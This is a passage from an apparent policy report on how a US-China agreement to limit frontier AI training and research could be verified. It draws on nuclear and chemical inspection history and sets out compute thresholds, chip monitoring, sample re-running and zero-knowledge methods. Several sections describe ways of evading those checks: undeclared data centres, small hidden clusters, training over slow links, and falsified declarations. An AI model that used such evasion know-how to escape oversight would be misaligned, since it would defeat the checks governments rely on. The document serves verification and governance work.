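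### What the law makes companies disclose

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to release a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents.

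California lets a developer redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The company therefore makes the first decision about what is secret, and the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to review the missing passages. It also doesn't require anyone to tell readers whether the redactions affected the findings, which METR had the right to do.

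The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and give regulators technical documentation on request. The European Commission can also test a model itself and ask for access to its source code, and its staff must by law protect trade secrets. These powers are closer to what an inspector would need, but they cover models sold in Europe rather than research that a company keeps to itself.

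Companies were disclosing little when these laws began. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, although some of the questions had changed. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing. xAI scored 14. IBM scored 95, which shows that a business can disclose a great deal, but IBM does not compete at the frontier and has less to lose.

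A government that wants more than this may have to pay for it. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case Monsanto brought over pesticide data, that trade secrets are a form of property. The government may therefore owe a company compensation if officials disclose secrets they promised to keep.

### How fear of industrial espionage shaped nuclear inspections

Negotiators have faced this problem before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required countries without nuclear weapons to open their civilian nuclear industries to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it placed no such duty on the five countries that had the weapons.

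West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries to compete with American and British ones. Their governments and companies feared that inspectors, some of them from competitor countries or the Soviet bloc, would take home the designs of new reactors and fuel plants. They also objected that American companies would escape the cost and disruption of inspection.

President Johnson answered the second complaint in December 1967 by offering to let the agency inspect American nuclear plants, except those directly important to national security. Britain made a similar offer. The agency later inspected only a few American plants, but the American government had accepted that its own companies should be open to the same inspections.

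Wolf Häfele and his colleagues at the Karlsruhe research centre in West Germany responded to the first complaint by proposing that inspectors follow the nuclear material instead of studying the plant. If inspectors measured the uranium and plutonium at a few "strategic points", such as where material entered and left the plant, they could tell whether any had gone missing without learning how the machinery in between worked. The treaty's preamble supports this principle.

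A committee of the agency's member states then spent 1970 and early 1971 writing a model inspection agreement, which the agency published as INFCIRC/153. It protects companies in several ways:

- The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must take every precaution to protect commercial secrets.
- A government can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors go to read them.
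- A government can ask for a boundary around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Inspectors then measure what goes into that step and what comes out.
- Routine inspections are confined to the agreed strategic points and have a ceiling. For reactors it averages 50 inspector-days a year each.
- A government can reject an individual inspector.

West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, so the protections helped to bring in the two countries whose companies had most to lose. But under them, routine inspectors saw little beyond the material that a government had declared. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha while scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings on the site. In 1997 the agency's members approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, again with protection for commercial secrets.

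The rules were narrow partly because of commercial fears, but also because many governments disliked foreign inspectors on principle. Still, the Iraqi case shows the danger of designing an inspection mainly around what companies want to hide.

### Why chemical companies helped to write their own inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans chemical weapons. Its inspectors have to visit ordinary factories because many of the ingredients also have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint pen ink and can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step.

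Chemical industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention throughout the 1980s. Companies let governments hold trial inspections at their plants, which showed both sides what an inspector could learn. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries publicly supported a ban on chemical weapons.

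One of the convention's two main answers to company secrecy is managed access, meaning inspection under rules that let a site shield information unrelated to compliance. Managed access matters most in a "challenge" inspection, which any member can demand at any site in another member's territory. The host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for banned or controlled chemicals, and have inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. A host that uses these protections must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

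The other part is an annex on confidentiality. Inspectors may request only the information they need, and colleagues may read it only if their work requires it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave, and a commission settles disputes over leaks.

The annex also states that the inspecting organisation is not liable for leaks by its own staff. American companies therefore wanted protection at home. In 1998 Congress let them sue the US government for losses that international inspectors caused, including the loss of trade secrets. It also allowed the president to refuse an inspection that threatened national security and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Both exceptions gave other governments an excuse for similar limits. In the convention's first 25 years, no member used its boldest provision, the challenge inspection, although inspectors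 have made thousands of routine visits to industry.

The companies had good reasons to help. A ban on nerve gas cost them almost no sales, and they wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons after Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens and a West German company helped Libya build a poison gas plant. They also stood to lose sales if their countries stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that do not join. As the Senate prepared to vote in 1997, the American industry association warned that rejection could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26.

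### Why drug companies resisted

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to check compliance. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and plants, accept visits to a random selection of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

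American drug and biotechnology companies objected to the routine visits because a single visit might lose a company the advantage it had gained from ten years of work on a drug. The secret in a biotechnology plant might be the organism itself, which a competitor could perhaps grow from a drop of liquid from a fermentation tank. An experienced visitor could also guess some of the valuable growing conditions from the equipment. This was less of a problem in chemical plants, where inspectors could test a sample for listed chemicals and ignore everything else.

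In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, saying it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". He also argued it would not catch cheaters. A small laboratory can grow dangerous microbes quickly and clean up before inspectors arrive, and nearly all its equipment has peaceful uses. The negotiations collapsed within weeks.

It is hard to say how much the companies' secrets mattered. Britain had held trial visits at its own drug plants and concluded that inspectors could do their work without exposing commercial secrets. The Bush administration also had military secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running secret biological defence projects, including one that built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The US government takes a company's objection more seriously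 when intelligence officials share it, and this is true of AI as well.

American drug companies accept intrusive inspection at home, where regulators walk through their factories and read their unpublished trial results. But these regulators work for the companies' own government, which can prosecute them for leaking, and a company that refused inspection could not sell its drugs.

### How far AI developers resemble these industries

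A cap on frontier AI would restrict the main product of the companies asked to help with it, whereas the companies that helped with the chemical weapons ban were not racing to make nerve gas. The table compares the three industries.

| | Chemical companies, 1993 | Drug companies, 2001 | Frontier developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the limit itself | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Their most advanced products |
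| What a visitor could take away | Process details | An organism or growing conditions | Methods and research results |
| Cost of staying out | Lost exports | Little | None yet |
| Could inspectors catch cheating? | Often | Doubtful | Probably for giant training runs, doubtful for research |

AI developers have a stronger motive to resist than either of the older industries, and their secrets leak as easily as the drug companies' did. The confidentiality rules could also be harder to enforce. Chemical engineers are plentiful, but most people who can judge a frontier training run have worked at one of a few companies or could earn far more by joining one. A five-year secrecy agreement is long enough, because competitors may discover the same ideas within months. But it would be difficult to prove that a former inspector had broken the agreement, because the new employer could say that its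 own researchers had the same idea.

Developers already accept some risk of leaks in order to hire one another's staff. California refuses to enforce most contracts that would stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers move between companies and take what they remember with them. A few inspectors would add to that risk. This argument applies less to leaks to Chinese competitors, because far fewer people move between American and Chinese laboratories. A developer could therefore reasonably show an American agency things that it would refuse to show an international one.

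The chemical case also suggests that governments can change a company's interests. Chemical companies had to weigh inspection under rules they had helped write against exclusion from export markets. Frontier developers face no comparable penalty for keeping inspectors out, but governments could create one by requiring developers to accept inspections before they can buy advanced chips or win large public contracts. That would work only if the main chip-producing countries kept to the same terms.

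### Competition law and rules that bind rivals

Developers that want to slow down together can't simply agree to do so, because American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are a poor defence. In the 1970s a society of engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1978, because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is dangerous. Earlier, in 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

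A joint pause by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would look much like these cases, since all three would withhold better products from customers. To check the pause, each company would also want to see the others' training schedules and chip use, and competitors that exchange such plans can break the law even if they have agreed on nothing else. Competition law therefore gives developers a respectable reason to keep their secrets from one another, even when they would rather not share them anyway.

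Governments can remove much of this barrier. Congress could pass an exemption, as it did in 1984 when it reduced the legal risk of joint research. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protects them from competition suits. The government used that power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Companies could also report to an agency instead of to one another, which would keep their plans from competitors.

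American law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even when the rules would hurt other competitors. Companies have some reason to ask, since a rule that binds them all keeps any one of them from falling behind because it tests carefully. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing of large models, a government power to block dangerous releases, and strong security for every frontier developer's model weights. The proposal is based on aviation regulation, where manufacturers show regulators designs that they hide from competitors.

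Such support can be self-interested, since rich companies can more easily afford expensive rules, and companies give up little by offering it before a law exists. The same rule may also affect companies unequally. If every developer opens its research to the same inspectors, the company with the best methods has the most to lose from a leak.

Amodei's testing proposal covers four risks, one of which is automated research that could accelerate the other three. His company, Anthropic, refused to show the Commons committee its evidence on automated research. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic would trust a professional tester with secrets that it won't give to politicians. An agreement with China would require Moonshot and DeepSeek to trust testers too, some of whom would probably be American.

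## Choosing limits that can be checked without exposing secrets

What inspectors learn depends partly on what an agreement limits. They would enforce a limit on chips by counting machines in data centres, but they would have to read researchers' notes to enforce a ban on certain experiments. Negotiators can therefore protect some secrets by choosing the right limit, but the easiest things to see are often only loosely connected with the danger.

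### Three tests for a limit

An ideal limit would closely track the danger, and outsiders could check whether a party was keeping to it without learning anything else. The table applies these tests to four things an agreement could limit.

| Limit on | Can outsiders see it? | Does it track the danger? | What does checking reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, in large data centres | Loosely, because the same chips train models and serve customers | Sites, quantities and some customers |
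| Size of training runs | Only with access to the data centre | Better, but less well each year | Training schedules, and perhaps code |
| Kinds of research | Rarely | Closely | Methods and results |
| Uses of models | Often only after the harm | Closely for misuse, poorly for loss of control | Users' conversations or military operations |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's abilities, because those are the source of the danger. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards may be too late. So they use the amount of computation as a stand-in for ability.

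More precise limits are harder to check. IFP does not call for a slowdown now, but if one became necessary, IFP would limit only the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research, which would sacrifice much less than a halt. Inspectors would then have to tell one kind of work from another inside a running data centre, whereas to enforce a shutdown they would only have to confirm that the power was off. IFP warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" AI could in practice mean pausing it.

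### What the draft agreement would limit

The draft by Scher and colleagues limits chips, training and research together, because progress could continue through whichever of them an agreement left alone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, and they describe their numbers as guesses. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. These are the main terms:

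- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.
- Developers may keep using models they have already trained, but may not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.
- A training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval in advance. The developer submits its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list.
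- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared data centre under monitoring.
- Researchers may not work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, or on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

The cap is low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four draft agreements whose caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, partly because nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

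Scher and colleagues also sketch six stages by which governments might reach such an agreement. First, the United States and China make a joint declaration on AI and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they open secure channels, notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems. In the third, they negotiate limits and test the checks, and in the fourth, the agreement takes effect. The last two stages are for working out how to build superintelligence safely and then doing so.

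The warning channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September belongs to the second stage. The two governments have not announced any agreement to notify each other of training runs or exchange yearly reports, and they have skipped the promise about cyberattacks.

### Turning a threshold into chips and days

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Training rarely keeps chips fully busy, so Scher and colleagues assume half that speed, or about 10¹⁵. Sixteen chips together then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the time they need to reach the cap is

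10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years.

The same calculation gives the times for larger groups of chips. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, although no company could use all its chips for one training run.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
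| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1.7 million | 6 seconds | 10 minutes |

The draft's limit of 16 unmonitored chips fits its cap on training, since 16 chips would take two years to exceed the cap and few people would wait that long. Large sites are a bigger problem because 10,000 H100s could complete about 310 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. If inspectors could account for 99% of the chips' time, the remaining 1% would be enough for three runs. To rule out even one, they would have to account for about 99.7%.

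A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be far easier to enforce, because the same site would need more than three years to reach it. But it would also allow models trained with a thousand times as much computation.

Existing law is little help. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that developers report their own compute figures and that regulators have no independent technical way to check them.

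### How better methods wear down a threshold

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found the computation needed for a given level of ability had been falling by a factor of three each year as methods improved. If that continued, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP when governments signed an agreement would need 10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ FLOP n years later.

| Years after signing | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
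|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

Soon after the fourth year, a developer could train that model without asking permission. By then, training right up to the cap would produce a model that would have taken about 80 times as much computation when the agreement began.

Automated AI research could make this happen sooner. If the computation needed fell ninefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would become outdated in half the time. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. By the same study's estimate, the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

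Governments could lower the threshold every year, but inspectors would then have to find and watch ever smaller groups of chips. The draft's main reason for restricting research is to avoid this. The draft acknowledges that its plan depends on AI continuing to need a great deal of computing and might fail against an approach that did not.

Scher and colleagues concentrated on training in their draft because, in August 2025, they thought that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI much just by running. METR's estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's model development suggests that models now can. An agreement signed today would probably also have to control how developers use the models they already have, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive checks.

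### The main families of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, some inside the chips, some attached to other data-centre equipment and some that rely on people. Several weak checks can be stronger together if no single trick defeats them all. The table compares the main types of check.

| Check | What it shows | What it exposes | How ready it is |
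|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | Little that a rival cannot already see, apart from electricity records | In use |
| Chip registers and supply-chain records | Who bought the chips and where they should be | Customers and orders | Sales records usable now; full registers need more work |
| Inspection of data centres | How many chips there are and whether they are on | Layout, security and some customers | Possible now |
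| Devices that report chip activity | What kind of work the chips are doing | From power use alone to details of the code | Simple meters usable now; secure meters inside chips years away |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether a developer described its work truthfully | Code and data, unless something shields them | Early pilots |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and intentions | Anything the person knows | Possible now |

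Satellites can pick out a data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this works well down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but much less well for smaller sites, because they look more like ordinary buildings. That figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records help for sites of similar size, but an inspector needs the local power company to provide them.

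Supply-chain records can account for chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace much of the rest, but perhaps a million chips would still have no known owner. New chips would be easier to follow because so few factories make them.

A chip could also help to prove its location. A server sends it a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key, and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two thousandths of a second means that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The owner would reveal only the chip's rough location, but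 the method works only if nobody else obtains the key.

Inspectors could visit data centres now if governments let them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Ansari argues that checks on AI should meet the agency's standard of using equipment that reveals tampering, because no equipment is completely tamper-proof.

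Some visits could take place by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote tours, in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera, as relatively established. It recommends developing such checks for export controls first, then using the experience in later agreements. That would give engineers practice, but Chinese officials may distrust methods that Americans first used to keep chips from China.

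Physical access can also make up for missing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restricting the connections between groups. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Slow connections would let the site keep serving customers but make large training runs impractical, and inspectors would not need to see any code. But researchers are getting better at training over slow connections, which is one reason the draft would restrict that research.

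Devices that monitor chips vary in how much they reveal. The simplest ones measure electricity use. Software using power and network readings has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but only where nobody was trying to fool it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors could later compare it with what the operator had declared. A meter inside each chip could count operations directly, but nobody has built one that is secure enough for a treaty.

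### Checking a sample of the work

Inspectors can check declared work by re-running parts of it instead of watching all of it. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and gives inspectors a short code calculated from each saved file. The code does not reveal the file's contents, but it will no longer match if the developer later changes the file. Inspectors then pick sections of the run at random, repeat the calculations and check whether they get the same result.

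Inspectors can catch a fairly small lie by re-running a small sample of a developer's work. Suppose a developer divides its work into 10,000 sections and describes 1% of them falsely. If inspectors re-run 300 sections at random, or 3% of the work, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false section (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But by the earlier arithmetic, a large site could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in well under 1% of a year, so inspectors there would need larger samples.

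The inspectors also need somewhere to repeat the work. They will see the developer's methods if they use their own computers, but the developer could rig the result if they use its machines. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust to calculate correctly and keep the contents secret, though they admit this is "a tall order".

### Proving a fact without revealing the data behind it

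Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem. An inspector would want to measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real warhead, but the measurements could reveal how to build one.

An information barrier is a device that takes secret measurements and displays only the conclusion. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated one to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos. It measured plutonium in a closed container, compared the results with agreed limits and showed a green or red light for each. For example, the Russians could learn that the container held more than a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium without learning the exact amount.

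The hard part is getting both sides to trust the device. The host wants to be sure it leaks no secrets, and the inspector wants to be sure it does not show green for an empty box. Whichever side last handled it alone could have altered it. No arms control treaty has used such a device to verify warheads.

A second method avoids relying on electronics to hide the data. In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied the idea to warheads. Their method compares an object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

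1. The inspector plans to fire neutrons through each object into a set of detectors. Suppose that 300 neutrons would reach one detector through a genuine warhead.
2. The host knows this number and secretly loads that detector with 700 counts beforehand. It does the same for every other detector, so that each total will come to 1,000.
3. The host prepares two identical sets of detectors. The inspector chooses at random which set to use with the accepted warhead and which with the object in question.
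4. If both objects are genuine, every detector reads 1,000. The inspector learns that they match but not how many neutrons passed through either.

A host with a fake warhead could load one set of detectors to suit the fake, but half the time the inspector would use that set with the genuine warhead, and the totals would be wrong. Over ten rounds, the host would escape detection less than once in a thousand attempts. In 2016, a team including Glaser and Goldston showed that the method could tell arrangements of metal cubes apart, but no treaty has used it.

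Part of this approach carries over to AI. When inspectors re-run samples, the developer also has to commit to a record before they choose at random what to test. Checking that a company is running the same model that passed its safety tests resembles comparing a warhead with an accepted one, and inspectors could do it without seeing the weights. IFP also describes a kind of information barrier, in which an AI system that both sides trust reads a developer's secret files, reports only whether the developer broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. Each government would worry that the other had trained the system to lie.

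The biggest difference is that a warhead inspector checks a single object in front of the detector, while an inspector verifying a cap on training has to account for everything a country's chips did for a year, including chips the inspector may not know about. Even a perfect proof about a declared run doesn't rule out an undeclared one. Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs are also currently too slow for frontier training, according to work that Ansari cites, so inspectors would still need computers that both sides trust.

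### Why research is the hardest thing to check

Research is closely tied to the danger, but it is hard to observe, and checking it would expose the secrets that companies value most. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who wrote the draft agreement with three others, lists 28 possible checks and concludes that it is still uncertain how well governments could verify a research ban.

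Much research needs little computing power. Scher cites a study of the advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the amount the draft agreement would leave unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small.

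Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them again with more computing power. If inspectors monitored all the large data centres, they could read the code for each training run and look for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. Someone could still make a discovery in secret but would struggle to test or use it at scale. This is the best argument that a research ban could work without a search of every laboratory. The argument is weaker if a government has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge.

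There are also relatively few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to frontier research. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would reduce total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find secret projects, and governments could use both immediately. His model for rewarding whistleblowers is an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would also protect whistleblowers' families. But an engineer in San Francisco could report a secret project far more safely than an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory could, so whistleblowing might reassure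 Washington less than it reassures Beijing.

For companies that declare their work, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read all of a developer's code and alert a human inspector only when it found signs of banned research. That would expose less than having people read everything, but someone would have to make sure the system saw all the code and could not be tricked. Other options, such as software that records what researchers do on their computers, would be much more intrusive. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression.

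If AI systems take over most research, watching people will no longer be enough. A developer can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, and copies are harder to find than scientists. Close monitoring of AI systems would raise fewer legal objections than close monitoring of people, but inspectors would have to know about nearly all the chips that could run those systems. Scher expects secret data centres to matter even more if models become good at AI research before governments reach an agreement. Given developers' progress in 2026, that order is more likely than the reverse.

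A ban also has to define what it covers. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. The draft leaves decisions about such cases to a new international body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes. To rule on a borderline project, the body's staff would have to understand the idea behind it, which the developer wants to keep secret.

### What engineers are building

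A few teams are already building or testing verification systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which the hardware engineering firm Amodo published after the July statement by AI company employees, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot system that records network traffic and re-runs samples of work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures.

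Both trials are far smaller than a frontier data centre, and both are by firms that would benefit from more spending on their technology. Lucid's is more informative because outsiders control the tests.

Barely 50 people in the world work on technical checks of this kind, by IFP's optimistic count. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. IFP wants CAISI and the AI industry to set up a consortium to pay for test sites. Companies would donate chips, and philanthropists would fund prizes. In one proposed contest, teams would make mock agreements and win money for cheating without getting caught, or for catching a cheat. IFP also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund working prototypes. None of this has government funding yet.

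Governments can fund verification research before a treaty requires it, as the United States did with Project Vela. The agency now called DARPA began the project around 1960 to improve the detection of nuclear explosions. Its satellites and seismic research later helped the United States monitor limits on nuclear testing.

Estimates of how long the work will take vary with the technology:

- Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on for existing chips in less than two years.
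- Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure meters inside chips, and another four years before enough of the world's chips have them.
- Scher and colleagues allow two to five years for a version that could resist a capable government trying to cheat in secret. If inspectors already knew where the chips were, they think technicians could then add the equipment to existing chips in one or two years.

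If leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic are right that their companies will fully automate AI research by 2028, most of this equipment will arrive too late. Until the equipment is ready, the draft agreement would place inspectors in data centres and require that any chips whose work they could not verify be switched off.

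## Agreeing who gives up an advantage first, and what follows cheating

The United States would lose more computing power than China if both switched off every chip that inspectors cannot check, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips. American officials would want Chinese sites opened to inspectors before switching off any chips, and Chinese officials would want American chips switched off before revealing their sites. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over a similar question in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

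### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a bomb, and license safer work such as medical research. This would simplify inspection, because any dangerous plant outside the authority's control would be a violation whatever its purpose.

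Baruch put the steps in this order:

1. Governments agree on a charter for the authority, which begins surveying the world's uranium and thorium.
2. The authority takes control of dangerous plants, and governments fix penalties for violations.
3. Once the system is working, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over the rest of its knowledge.

The Soviet Union would therefore have had to admit foreign surveyors while the United States still had its bombs. American scientists would also have remembered how to make them, so the United States could have rearmed first if the plan collapsed.

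Baruch also wanted to remove the veto, which under the United Nations Charter let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block a punishment. He argued that there was no time for long debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. But most members of the United Nations then sided with Washington, so without a veto Moscow could expect them to decide whether it had cheated and what to do about it.

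Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His draft would have banned atomic weapons and required existing ones to be destroyed within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). Each government would have punished violations under its own laws. Only the United States had any to destroy, and it could not have checked whether Soviet scientists were building a bomb.

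Neither side gave way. The commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but by early 1947 the plan had no chance of taking effect, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Whether any version could have succeeded

Historians disagree about whether better terms would have saved the plan. Baruch had hardened an earlier American report, which relied on openness and early warning more than on punishment. Dean Acheson, who oversaw that report, thought Baruch's language about punishment added nothing useful and would almost certainly lead Moscow to refuse. The United States also tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks.

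The pessimists point to Joseph Stalin, who had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) judges that he would not accept any plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might lock in the American advantage, even briefly. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* reports that papers from his files show he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable.

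Truman was hardly more flexible. His government was bringing its soldiers home from Europe while Soviet troops remained there, and was relying on the bomb to make up for its smaller force. He told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

The Soviet papers support the pessimists, and dropping the attack on the veto would not have settled which side had to give up its advantage first. However, the papers can't show how Stalin would have answered an offer to stop making bombs during the talks, because Truman never made that offer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that even radical plans for international control can attract broad support, though some of it may be cynical. Both the American and Soviet governments wanted to be seen as having tried to reach an agreement.

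### The order of concessions on AI

In an AI agreement, the United States would be in roughly the position it held in 1946. It has far more computing power than China, and its best models are some months ahead. A freeze at today's levels would preserve that lead. China would probably want more chips, or a promise of equal limits, before it opened its data centres to inspectors. The United States would want inspections first, because it could not recover chips it had already delivered.

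The American lead in AI is also much smaller than the country's nuclear lead in 1946, when the Soviet Union had no bomb. This makes equal limits easier to imagine, but the United States could lose its lead within months if it made a concession.

Breaking the exchange into small steps would reduce the risk of going first. If each side's concessions are worth 100 in total and the two exchange them in 20 equal steps, whoever moves first in a round risks losing only 5. Baruch's plan also had stages, but it scheduled the Soviet Union's main concessions early and the United States' late.

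Some concessions are much easier to take back than others. A company can restart a paused training run, but a government that has revealed where its data centres are cannot make their locations secret again. The first steps should therefore be ones either side can undo. For example, Washington could relax the restrictions it imposed in November on Chinese companies renting computing power in Malaysia or Singapore. In return, China could admit inspectors to a few commercial data centres whose locations are already public. If the inspections stopped, the chips' owners could cut off access the same day, because the chips would still be outside China.

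The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council, so either could veto a resolution against itself. An agreement would therefore have to let each side respond to cheating without the other's consent.

### Why a short lead makes cheating more frightening

A violation is easier to tolerate if it takes years to matter. British admirals in the 1920s could accept a slightly oversized foreign battleship because they would have time to build another battleship themselves. There might be less time to respond to a violation of an AI agreement, particularly if the cheater used AI to do its research.

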